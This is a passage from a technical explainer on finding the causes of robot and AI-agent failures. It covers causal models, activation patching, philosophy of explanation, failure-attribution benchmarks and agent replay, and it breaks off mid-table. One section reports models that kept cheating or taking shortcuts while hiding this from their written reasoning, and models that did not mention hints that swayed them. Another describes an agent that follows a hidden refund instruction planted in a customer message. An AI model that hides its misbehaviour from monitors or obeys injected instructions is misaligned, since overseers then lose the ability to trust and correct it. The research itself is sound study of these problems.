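The search also handles preemption poorly, because it only changes variables and never holds one at its actual value while changing another. In the earlier example of the two robot arms, stopping the first arm alone would not have saved the box, so the search would go on to test pairs of changes and return the explanation that both arms set off. Halpern's definition identifies the first arm alone as the cause.

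A control program is most useful for explaining decisions. It can show why the cart never issued a braking command, but it can't show why the brakes failed to grip unless someone has modelled the brakes too. The method also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same results, which Love and colleagues call its biggest limitation. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026) describes work on noisy and uncertain settings.

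### Intervening inside a neural controller

Some robots, such as those controlled by a vision-language-action model, have no readable program to convert. This kind of model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Engineers can read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

Activation patching is one way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. An activation is a value that the network computes between input and output. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) run the network on a normal input and on an altered one, copy an activation from the normal run into the altered run, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, the part of the network that produced the activation carries information that matters to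 the behaviour.

Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test a simpler causal model of the whole computation. The researcher proposes a few variables with equations and matches each variable to a part of the network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, defines the simple model as an abstraction of the network if swapping a variable's value in the model always gives the same output as the matching swap in the network.

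*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) provides a small example. An apple is on the left and a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The simple model has three variables:

- V, the layout: where each object is
- S, the requested object
- G, the target location, which is the location that V gives for S

The robot should reach left. Now take a second run, called the donor, with a different layout or instruction, and copy one variable's value from it into the original run. The model predicts where the robot will reach:

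| Donor run | Copy V | Copy S | Copy G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, "pick up the banana" | Right | Right | Left |
| Same layout, "pick up the banana" | Left | Right | Right |
| Objects swapped, "pick up the apple" | Right | Left | Right |

In the first row, the donor's banana is on the left. Copying S makes the robot look for a banana in the original scene, where it is on the right. Copying G transfers only "left", so nothing changes. Each variable has a different pattern across the three rows, so the researchers can work out what a given part of the network carries.

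The experiments used more than 775,000 patches on three robot controllers. Early in the computation, the part of the network that processes the noun behaved like S, and the parts that process the image behaved like V. The module that generates movements received input that behaved like G, mostly through one to three adjacent layers. As a check, a version of one controller was trained with only three of the 36 connections to that module. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. A version that kept one connection from elsewhere in the network succeeded in 17.8%. The patches covered only the first moment of each task, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions, so they don't show what the network computes while the gripper is closing.

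*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score for how well a causal model matches a network. It is the share of swaps that give the same output in both. *PLOT* (2026) cautions that a high score supports the match only for the input pairs tested.

A more serious problem is that a researcher can have too much freedom in choosing the mapping between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. On a language task, they even matched networks with random parameters to an algorithm with 100% accuracy. A perfect score can therefore come from the mapping instead of the network. Most researchers allow only linear mappings,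 which avoids this trivial result but assumes that networks store information linearly. Trying the same mapping on an untrained network is a sensible control.

Interventions of this kind can also change what real robots do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found internal patterns linked to the speed and direction of movement and used them to steer a simulated robot and a physical arm.

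Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to explain a common failure in which a controller that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket may drop it on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres. They recorded a controller's activations during one task, then copied them back into the controller at every step while it faced a different scene and instruction. One controller, π0.5, followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. Two others did so in 52.1% and 57.0% of episodes. In a test with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm after making the recording. With the copied activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

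Grant and colleagues conclude that these activations represent positions on the table rather than objects, and that this explains why such controllers fail when objects move. The first conclusion is well supported, since random changes of the same size produced the recorded task in only 1 of 48 trials on the real arm. The second is less well supported, because copying old activations at every step overrides what the controller would have computed from the new scene. The arm would therefore go to the old position even if the controller normally tracked objects well. Without the copied activations, the real arm did go to the moved object.

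Full patching takes a separate run for every part of the network, so researchers often use an estimate called attribution patching, which needs fewer runs. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for one robot controller but only 0.09 for another. An investigator can therefore use the estimate to identify candidate parts but should confirm them with full patching.

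### From what a network encodes to why it failed

Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, argues that most patching studies answer a general question about what a network encodes, when an accident raises a specific question about what caused it. Ko's example is a simulated robot that drives at 1 metre per second towards a person 2 metres away. The failure is coming within 0.3 metres. Three internal signals control the robot's acceleration a:

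a = −2h(1 − s) + g

The hazard signal h is 1 when a person is in view, and it triggers braking. The suppressor s blocks the braking when it is 1, and it is 1 throughout. The drive g speeds the robot up whenever the robot's speed v falls below 1 metre per second, with g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v). Since the robot never slows down, g stays at 0.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Too close after 1.7 seconds |
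| Set s to 0 for the first step only | Brakes, then speeds up again; too close 0.1 seconds later than before |
| Set s to 0 throughout | Slows to 0.5 metres per second; too close after 3.3 seconds |
| Set s to 0 throughout and hold g at 0 | Stops in time |

The suppressor is an actual cause of the accident under Halpern's definition, because the robot stops if s changes and g keeps the value it actually had. But switching off the suppressor alone doesn't prevent the accident, because the drive then undoes the braking, so a repair has to deal with both signals. An investigator who looked only at the first step would see full braking and wrongly conclude that switching off the suppressor is enough. One who followed the whole run would see the accident happen anyway, and might wrongly conclude that the suppressor was not a cause.

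Ko therefore recommends allowing changes at any step, searching for backups in each incident, and judging the result by whether the accident happens in the full run. Some real input should also be able to produce the changed values. Ko acknowledges that the example fits this last requirement poorly, because the controller would never produce a robot that has slowed down while its drive stays idle. Ko did not test the proposal on a real controller, and searching for backups among millions of internal signals remains an open problem.

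A successful patch may leave the original fault in place. Suppose a smear on the lens makes a controller mistake a banana for an apple. Copying in the layout signal from a clean run would correct the reach, and the faulty signal was an intermediate cause of the error. But an engineer who stopped there might retrain the network instead of cleaning the lens.

An investigator also can't count on having a complete account of the network. The apple-and-banana study traced only three variables. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how one interpretability team turned to a more pragmatic approach that relies on tasks researchers can test on today's models. An investigator can explain one failure without a complete account, but it is then hard to rule out a backup mechanism that nobody has found.

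### How a wrong model gives a confident answer

All of these methods will usually produce an answer even if the model is wrong, with no sign of the mistake in the answer. Suppose a real gripper sometimes twists a cube when releasing it, and a twisted cube always falls. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's simulation left out this twisting, and their network has no variable for it. If a twisted cube falls from 5 cm with an offset of 1.5 cm, the search will still return "too high", with a predicted success of 0.91 for a lower drop.

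An engineer can look for a missing variable by repeating the failed drop with every recorded variable held fixed. If some cubes fall and others stay on, something outside the model is affecting the outcome, or the process is partly random. Video of the two groups may show which explanation is right, and in this case it would show the twist.

A missing variable does more damage when the data come from a robot's ordinary working log. Suppose some cubes are warped, nobody records this, and drop height makes no difference. Warped cubes fall 80% of the time and flat ones 10%. The arm usually holds warped cubes higher because they sit badly in the gripper.

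| | Warped cubes | Flat cubes | Cubes that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high drops | 90 | 10 | 73 |
| 100 low drops | 10 | 90 | 17 |

A network learned from this log would have an arrow from height to falling, and the robot would attribute most of its failures to height. Warping is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If the engineer chose the heights at random, each group would contain about 50 warped cubes and about 45 would fall, so the false arrow would disappear. But the network would still have no variable for warping, so it couldn't explain why any particular cube fell. Where randomising isn't practical, a robot may have to allow for confounders it can't observe. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) develops planning methods that do this.

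Models derived from a control program can lack an arrow even when they have all the right variables. Love and colleagues show that if the engineer forgets to list something a node changes, the search will never trace a failure back through that change. Likewise, if the cart's engineer forgot to list the lidar as an input to the obstacle check, the program's report would include the camera's miss but not the lidar. Adding every possible arrow would avoid this but make the search much larger. Testing the missing arrows takes less work. If the model has no arrow from the lidar to braking, someone can cover the camera, put a cardboard box in front of the lidar, and see whether the cart brakes.

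Coarse intervals cause a different error. If the cube with the 1.5 cm offset had fallen from 4.6 cm instead of 5 cm, the prediction would still be 0.58 and the explanation would still be "too high", because both heights are in the same interval. But 4.5 cm is in the next interval down, so according to the model, lowering the gripper by one millimetre would raise the chance of success to 0.91. This jump comes from averaging over each interval, not from the physics.

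An engineer can test whether an explanation depends on where the interval boundaries fall by shifting them half an interval and learning the table again. Narrower intervals do not always help, because they leave less data for each setting. The cube network has 175 combinations of offsets and height, with about 114 simulated drops in each, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. With ten intervals per variable, there would be 1,000 combinations with 20 drops each, and the error could reach 11 points. A coarser model can even be more accurate. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a formal example in which a simplified model correctly predicts the effects of interventions that the detailed model gets wrong.

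Simulator error may affect the cube example directly. On the real robots, success began to decline at drop heights of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than in the simulation. The explanation recommended a drop from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm, so a real cube dropped from the recommended height might well fall too. The overall agreement of about 70% does not show this, because the errors were largest at the higher drops, the ones explained as "too high". An engineer should check the simulator near both the failure and the proposed repair.

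The most direct check is to try the repair on the real robot. If the true chance of success is 0.91, ten drops would produce five or fewer successes only about one time in a thousand, so that result would be good reason to reject the explanation.

Learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's actions will do, can have a fault that *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) calls "failure insensitivity". If a simulator predicts success for nearly every action, nearly every change looks like a repair, and a search will return whichever one it tries first. Before trusting the simulator's explanations, an engineer should test it on actions that are bound to fail, such as releasing the cube 4 cm off-centre, and check that it predicts a fall.

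## Why a good predictor of failure may be a poor explanation

A simulator that passes such checks will forecast failures well, but its forecasts may not explain them. The philosopher Carl Hempel came close to defining an explanation as whatever predicts the event. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), he and Paul Oppenheim argued that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. They held that a prediction has the same form, except that we make the deduction before the event. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis.

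Hempel later split the thesis into two claims in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, because of cases such as Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks that appear before the measles rash. The spots predict the rash but don't seem to explain it. Hempel suggested that we may doubt whether the spots are always followed by measles, since injecting a little virus into the cheek might produce only the spots.

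### Predictions that explain nothing

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Anyone who knows the sun's angle can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the reverse. Both deductions meet Hempel's requirements for an explanation, yet the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. Philosophers usually credit the example to Sylvain Bromberger.

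The barometer raises a different problem. A falling reading predicts a storm without causing it, because falling air pressure produces both.

Van Fraassen resisted the usual lesson of the flagpole with a story about a tower whose owner chose its height so that the shadow would reach a certain terrace every evening. The owner's plan for the shadow, made before the tower was built, determined the height, though the shadow itself seems to explain it. Moving the terrace after the tower was finished would not have changed the tower's height.

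Hempel's other claim, that every explanation could have been a prediction, also has a well-known counterexample. Michael Scriven pointed out that most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. A doctor who knew only that a patient was infected should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis, yet if the patient did, the infection explains why. Hempel replied that the infection must then be only part of the explanation, because something else distinguishes the patients who develop paresis. Rare robot failures follow the same pattern. If a loose cable snags one cube in fifty, an engineer who sees the cable should still predict success, even though the cable explains why that one cube fell.

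### Asking what a change would do

The account of explanation in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) deals with the flagpole and the barometer. It requires an explanation to show how the outcome would have differed if someone had intervened on the factor it cites. Sawing two metres off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip doesn't change the pole's height.

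This matters for repairs. Suppose a warehouse log covers 100 cart runs, half on the early shift and half on the late shift. Late carts have usually been working all day, so 40 of the 50 late runs start with a low battery, compared with 10 of the 50 early runs. The aisles are also darker in the evening, so the cameras miss more obstacles. Late runs fail 40% of the time and early runs 10%, whatever the battery level.

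| | Low battery | Charged | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late shift | 16 of 40 fail | 4 of 10 fail | 20 of 50 fail |
| Early shift | 1 of 10 fails | 4 of 40 fail | 5 of 50 fail |
| Both shifts | 17 of 50 fail (34%) | 8 of 50 fail (16%) | 25 of 100 fail |

A low battery is a useful warning sign here. A supervisor who could watch only half the runs would catch 17 of the 25 failures by choosing the carts with low batteries, and only 12 or 13 by choosing at random. But charging every cart would prevent none of the failures. There would still be 20 on the late shift and 5 on the early shift.

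The difference is between finding a battery low and making it low. With the arrow notation for interventions, and a vertical bar for "given", the probabilities are:

- P(fail | battery = low) = 17/50 = 0.34
- P(fail | [battery ← low]) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25
- P(fail | [battery ← charged]) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25

The 0.34 comes from a group of runs in which four out of five were late. The other two lines are for the case where someone drains or charges every battery, which leaves equal numbers of early and late runs. This calculation is valid only if nothing apart from the shift influences both the battery and the chance of failure.

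Fully charging every battery would also make the predictor less accurate. A program trained on the old log would forecast 16 failures in the next 100 runs, but about 25 would occur.

A trial of charging the batteries could still mislead an engineer, which is why Woodward defines an intervention strictly. An intervention must set the variable regardless of what normally determines it, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be independent of the outcome's other causes. Suppose charging takes all night, so the 40 late runs with low batteries move to the early shift. They now fail 10% of the time, and total failures drop from 25 to 13. The engineer would credit the batteries, but daylight caused the drop. To test the batteries alone, the engineer could swap in charged ones and keep the runs on the late shift.

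Some philosophers object that this account is circular because the definition of an intervention already mentions causes. Woodward accepts that it doesn't reduce causation to anything simpler. But the engineer can test whether the battery causes failures without already knowing the answer. The test requires knowing other causal facts, such as that swapping a battery doesn't brighten the aisle.

### When a predictor is also causal

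A predictor can support a repair if its data come from randomised trials, which rule out confounders. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022), in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, used a cube-stacking model built on such data to prevent failures. If the predicted chance of success is too low, their program searches for a better setting before dropping the cube, instead of afterwards, and moves the cube there.

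The model was trained on 40,000 simulated drops with random offsets and heights, then tested on 40,000 new ones. Its recommended corrections reduced the failure rate in the test from 74% to 1.9%. The corrections therefore prevented failures, at least in simulation, whereas charging the carts would not have.

Preventing failures is still weaker evidence of a good explanation than it looks. The model predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded, so the program often corrected drops unnecessarily. A rule that always centred the cube and lowered the gripper would probably prevent just as many failures without identifying what was wrong with any particular drop.

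In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's second experiment, the model that prevented slightly more failures was worse at explaining them. The task was to stack three cubes on a base, and 81% of the towers failed without corrections. A model trained on single drops, used separately for each cube, cut the failure rate to 18%. A model of the whole tower needed 20 times as much data and did slightly worse, at 20%, but only this model could trace a collapse to an earlier cube. In one example, the first cube was too far to the left, and the tower stayed up until a later cube landed on it, so an engineer who looked only at the last drop would have corrected the wrong one. When the researchers repeated this example three times with real cubes, the tower fell once after the second cube and twice after the third.

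The range of the trials also affects which causes a model finds. When Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro used mostly low drops for the tower experiment, the arrow from drop height to success disappeared from the model. Height made no measurable difference over those few centimetres, though it still mattered in general. Woodward's account allows for this because it requires a causal relation to hold under only some interventions. An engineer should therefore read "height is irrelevant" as a claim about the heights in the trials.

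Even a predictor learned from perfect random trials describes only an overall tendency, which may not explain a particular failure. If charged and uncharged carts fail at equal rates, charging doesn't change the total number of failures. But a flat battery could still have stalled one cart in a doorway, while a weak battery slowed another enough that it stopped before hitting a box.

### Naming the culprit from a transcript

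The usual record of an AI agent's failure is a transcript of messages, commands and results, which is often too long to read carefully. Researchers have therefore used language models to read transcripts and identify the agent or step that caused the failure, a task they call failure attribution. In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from teams of cooperating agents. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, while the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

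The definition of a decisive step is causal. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write it as

t* = min {t : correcting step t makes the run succeed},

which means the earliest step that, if someone corrected it and let the agents continue, would have turned the failure into a success. The experts who labelled Who&When didn't make these corrections, however. They read each transcript and judged what would have happened.

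Some failures have no decisive step under this definition. In Case B, the sensors and the brakes had both failed, so no single repair would have stopped the cart. An agent run can likewise contain two errors where correcting only one would not prevent the failure. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. The method also estimates what would follow from each correction, and it improved step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27%. But a language model makes these estimates by predicting the rest of the run, so if it misjudges how the agents behave, its counterfactuals will also be distorted.

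Scores have risen since 2025. Jin and colleagues compared several methods on Who&When and on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026). The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method's first choice was the labelled step. GPT-5.6 Luna is a general language model that reads either the whole transcript at once or one step at a time. ReCast is a small network trained to rank steps using another language model's internal activations.

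| Method | Who&When, automatically built teams | Who&When, hand-built teams | Who&When Pro, text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole transcript | 27.4 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | 63.6 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 91.4 |

The runs by hand-built teams are longer, which helps to explain the lower scores in that column. Larger models did not consistently do better on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), and in one model family the 1.5-billion-parameter version did worse than the 0.5-billion-parameter one.

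A ranker like ReCast learns to predict where the label will be, and it can do so from clues unrelated to the cause of the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested rules that used only a step's position in the run, not what the agent did there. On one set of retail tasks with conventional labels, such rules reached an accuracy of 0.964. Only 66 of 596 failures had a verifiable turning point, after which the remaining correct actions could no longer produce the required result. On these 66, the best positional rule scored 0.442, compared with 0.425 for random guessing.

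Who&When Pro has a better basis for its labels. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, inserts an error there, and keeps the runs that then fail. Each of the 12,326 resulting failures has a real foil, the successful run that shared its opening steps, so nobody has to guess where the trouble began. One successful run doesn't prove that the agent would always have succeeded from that point, but it is much better evidence than a reader's opinion.

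The 91.4% score still warrants some caution. Inserted errors may differ in style from agents' own mistakes, and a ranker trained on inserted errors could learn to recognise that style. ReCast's much lower scores on Who&When are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on different data for that test.

### Are the low scores the benchmark's fault?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores on Who&When are low because the benchmark accepts only one right answer. The paper releases MP-Bench, for which three experts marked every step they considered responsible in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% by just one. Some pairs of experts disagreed in about 60% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst faults agents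 for not searching the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

They therefore ranked the steps in each log by how many experts had marked them, and had language models rank the steps too, based on three readings. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for placing widely marked steps near the top. On hand-built teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On automatically built teams, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that the models already had an ability that earlier benchmarks did not reveal.

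Their evidence that experts disagree is strong, and a benchmark that accepts only one answer will sometimes mark a reasonable one wrong. But they changed the scoring rule along with the answer key. Their rule can give a ranking substantial credit even when its top choice is wrong, while Who&When gives no credit for a wrong answer. To isolate the effect of the answer key, they would have to score the same single answers twice, once against one expert and once against all three.

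Their own results also suggest that capturing several perspectives isn't what raised the scores. They varied the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers differ from one reading to the next. Switching from the normal setting to no randomness left GPT-5.1's score at 0.552 and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 0.592 to 0.587.

Disagreement on this scale could not explain a score of 14.2% either. If experts choosing a single step disagreed in 60% of runs, one expert would still match another in 40%. That is only a rough ceiling, since the experts for MP-Bench could mark several steps, but it is far above 14.2%.

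A clearer definition can reduce the disagreement without improving the models' scores much. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two independent annotators reached an agreement of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of six leading language models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

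The correct answers in Who&When Pro don't depend on expert opinion, but GPT-5.6 Luna still found only a third of them when it read the whole transcript at once, not far above chance. When it read step by step, it found nearly two-thirds, about twice its best score on Who&When. So poor labels probably explain part of the low scores on Who&When, but the models' difficulty with long transcripts explains much of the rest.

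Some of the experts may also have answered different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went off course in a way that led to the failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have prevented it. Suppose an agent misreads a date at step 3 and doesn't check it at step 9, when it should have. One expert might choose step 3 because it is the origin, while another might choose step 9 because it seems the best place to add a safeguard. Both could be right, and marking one of them wrong would hide the ambiguity in the question.

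Even when readers agree on a step, it may not have caused the failure. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents around the steps that language models had marked. The agent's chance of success did not drop at 66% of those steps.

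### The agent's own account

An investigator can also ask the agent why it failed, or read the reasoning it wrote as it worked. That reasoning may record something no outside observer could see, such as how the agent understood an ambiguous instruction. But the agent's account is generated text, and training shapes it along with the rest of the agent's behaviour.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally fell on the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the problem was mostly solved. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring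 Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from a deliberate penalty. The model kept cheating at coding tasks but learned to hide its intent.

Researchers can catch such omissions by changing a factor and checking whether the account mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with and without a hint at the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably made the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so when an account doesn't mention a factor, that is poor evidence that the factor had no effect. Both models are now old, but the method works on any model.

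Other researchers ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that models' explanations helped with predicting their news summaries but were much less useful for their medical suggestions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a study of 18 models and 7,000 related questions about health, business and ethics. They measure the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

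gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The predictors were other language models, so the result doesn't directly show that people would benefit as much. A model's explanations of its own behaviour were more useful than those from other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading.

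A false explanation can score well on this measure. Suppose that in the 100 warehouse runs, the control software halves a cart's speed on every late run and never on an early one, but its explanation for one slow run is that the battery was low. Someone who believes this will predict slow runs whenever the battery is low, and will be right about the 40 late runs with low batteries and the 40 early runs with charged ones. That is 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the gain is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 60%. Only the other 20 runs, where the shift and the battery lead to different predictions, could show that the explanation is false.

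A high gain therefore shows that an explanation carries information about the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that the factor in the explanation caused that behaviour, unless the test includes cases that separate this factor from others that usually occur with it. These studies also concern patterns across many questions, and a model that correctly describes how it generally behaves may still give the wrong reason for one failed run.

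Asking a model directly about counterfactuals hasn't avoided the problem. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, then gave them the edited input. When the models could change any amount of the input, the edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little, and their answer stayed the same.

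An agent's account of its failure is most useful as a source of possible causes to test. Suppose the agent that deleted the files says it took "clear the folder" to mean "empty it". The investigator should note whether this reading appears in the agent's reasoning from before the deletion or only in its answer to a later question, because a later answer may be a plausible reconstruction. In either case, the investigator can test the explanation by rerunning the task with a specific change, such as replacing "clear" with "sort".

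## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the agent

Rerunning the file-sorting task once with "sort" in place of "clear" would not establish why the agent deleted the files. If the files survive, the new wording may have saved them, or the agent may have acted differently by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can fail a task on one run and complete it on the next with nothing changed.

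The test therefore needs a comparison group:

1. Restore the state just before the suspect step, including the files, the databases and the messages that the agent had seen.
2. Change one thing.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, and repeat this several times.
4. Restore the same state again, change nothing, and let the agent continue the same number of times.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this comparison into a score. If the agent took action a at the suspect step and someone proposes a′ instead, then

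effect of a′ = (share of runs that succeed after a′) − (share of runs that succeed after a).

Suppose the files survive in 17 of 20 runs that begin with "sort" and in 6 of 20 that begin with "clear". The effect of the new wording is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55. Without the "clear" runs, the investigator would have attributed all 17 successes to the new wording.

Agents often recover unaided, even from stubborn failures. Canale and Soulis had agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. They kept 62 failed runs that rarely succeeded when restarted from the agent's first irreversible action (3.5% of the time, on average). When they restarted the same runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action there, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

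Researchers can't take this baseline from another study. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failures by teams of agents from the beginning, up to three times each, and only 6.90% ever succeeded. Chance also affected successful runs. Of 54 that were rerun three times each, 39 failed at least once.

In one failure that Canale and Soulis studied, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, but the final email it sent was incomplete. Thirteen language models each read the record and proposed one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then tried each action five times.

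| Proposed change | Models proposing it | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last proposal made things worse, because the agent had a fair chance of recovering from that point without the change to the refund. The table also contains repairs at two steps that are nine steps apart. Canale and Soulis accept that their score rewards an effective repair, even if it isn't at the earliest cause of the failure.

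Five runs per group is a small sample. If looking up the order at step 34 made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the changed group by chance about one time in twelve. An investigator with one important failure to explain should do more runs.

Most replays estimate how much changing the suspected cause would alter the chance of failure from the particular state the agent was in. This is much closer to the individual case than a tendency across all runs, but even a large number of reruns does not establish what would have happened this time, which matters for identifying actual causes. A strict counterfactual would change only the suspected cause and keep the random draws behind each of the agent's choices, which are part of the failure's context in a structural causal model. This is hard to do with a language model, because once the text differs, the same random number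 can select a different word.

### Choosing what to change

The change determines what the comparison estimates.

| Change | In the file-sorting case | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the decision | Let the agent choose again just before it deletes the files | How far the outcome still depended on that choice |
| Insert another decision | Replace the delete command with a move command | Whether that action would have rescued the run |
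| Edit what the agent sees | Replace "clear" with "sort" | How much the wording contributed |
| Alter the environment | Make the folder refuse deletions without confirmation | Whether a safeguard would have prevented the loss |
| Switch to another model | Let a different model continue from the same point | Whether the failure depends on the model |

Unlike a redraw, an inserted decision requires a theory about what the agent should have done. It is also the easiest to misread. If moving the files would have saved them, that shows how the failure could have been avoided, but not why the agent chose to delete them. To explain that choice, the investigator has to change something that came before it.

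### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) bases its method on the first kind of change. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issues the refund would miss the cause, because that step only carries out a decision the agent has already made.

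Shah's method goes back to each step in turn, lets the agent choose again, and runs forward many times. The difficulty is that the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose an agent opens a calendar at step 1, misreads a date at step 3, skips a check at step 9 and sends a wrong invitation at step 10. The reruns might come out like this:

| The agent chooses again from | Reruns that fail | Improvement on the recorded failure |
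|---|---|---|
| Step 1, opening the calendar | 20% | 80 points |
| Step 3, misreading the date | 20% | 80 points |
| Step 4, just after the misreading | 60% | 40 points |
| Step 9, skipping the check | 60% | 40 points |
| Step 10, sending the invitation | 100% | None |

Rerunning the agent from the step where it opened the calendar seems to help as much as rerunning it from the step where it misread the date, even though opening the calendar was harmless. Rerunning from the earlier step helps only because the agent gets another chance to read the date correctly. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't show which step caused the failure.

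Shah's solution is to pick the latest step with a clear effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here, that is step 9. Shah calls this step the point of commitment because after it the agent can no longer rescue the run by choosing again.

This is a sensible place for a safeguard, but the trouble may have begun earlier. The rule misses the misreading at step 3, which mattered just as much, but comparing neighbouring rows reveals it. The failure rate is 40 points higher for runs that restart at step 4, which keep the misreading, than for runs that restart at step 3, which don't. It rises by another 40 points between steps 9 and 10. Shen and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in their restarts.

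The rule can also pick different steps for the same failure, depending on how many reruns the investigator does. If choosing again at step 10 rescued one run in twenty, an investigator who did 20 reruns would probably miss the effect and pick step 9. An investigator who did 500 would detect it and pick step 10.

### Sharing the credit between two errors

When a failure needs two errors together, testing the steps one at a time counts that failure twice. Shah divides the credit using the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. This method adds the steps one by one in every possible order and averages how much each step raises the chance of failure when it is added.

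In Shah's test, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the agent chooses again. The chance of failure depends on which of the two recorded errors the rerun keeps:

| Recorded errors kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
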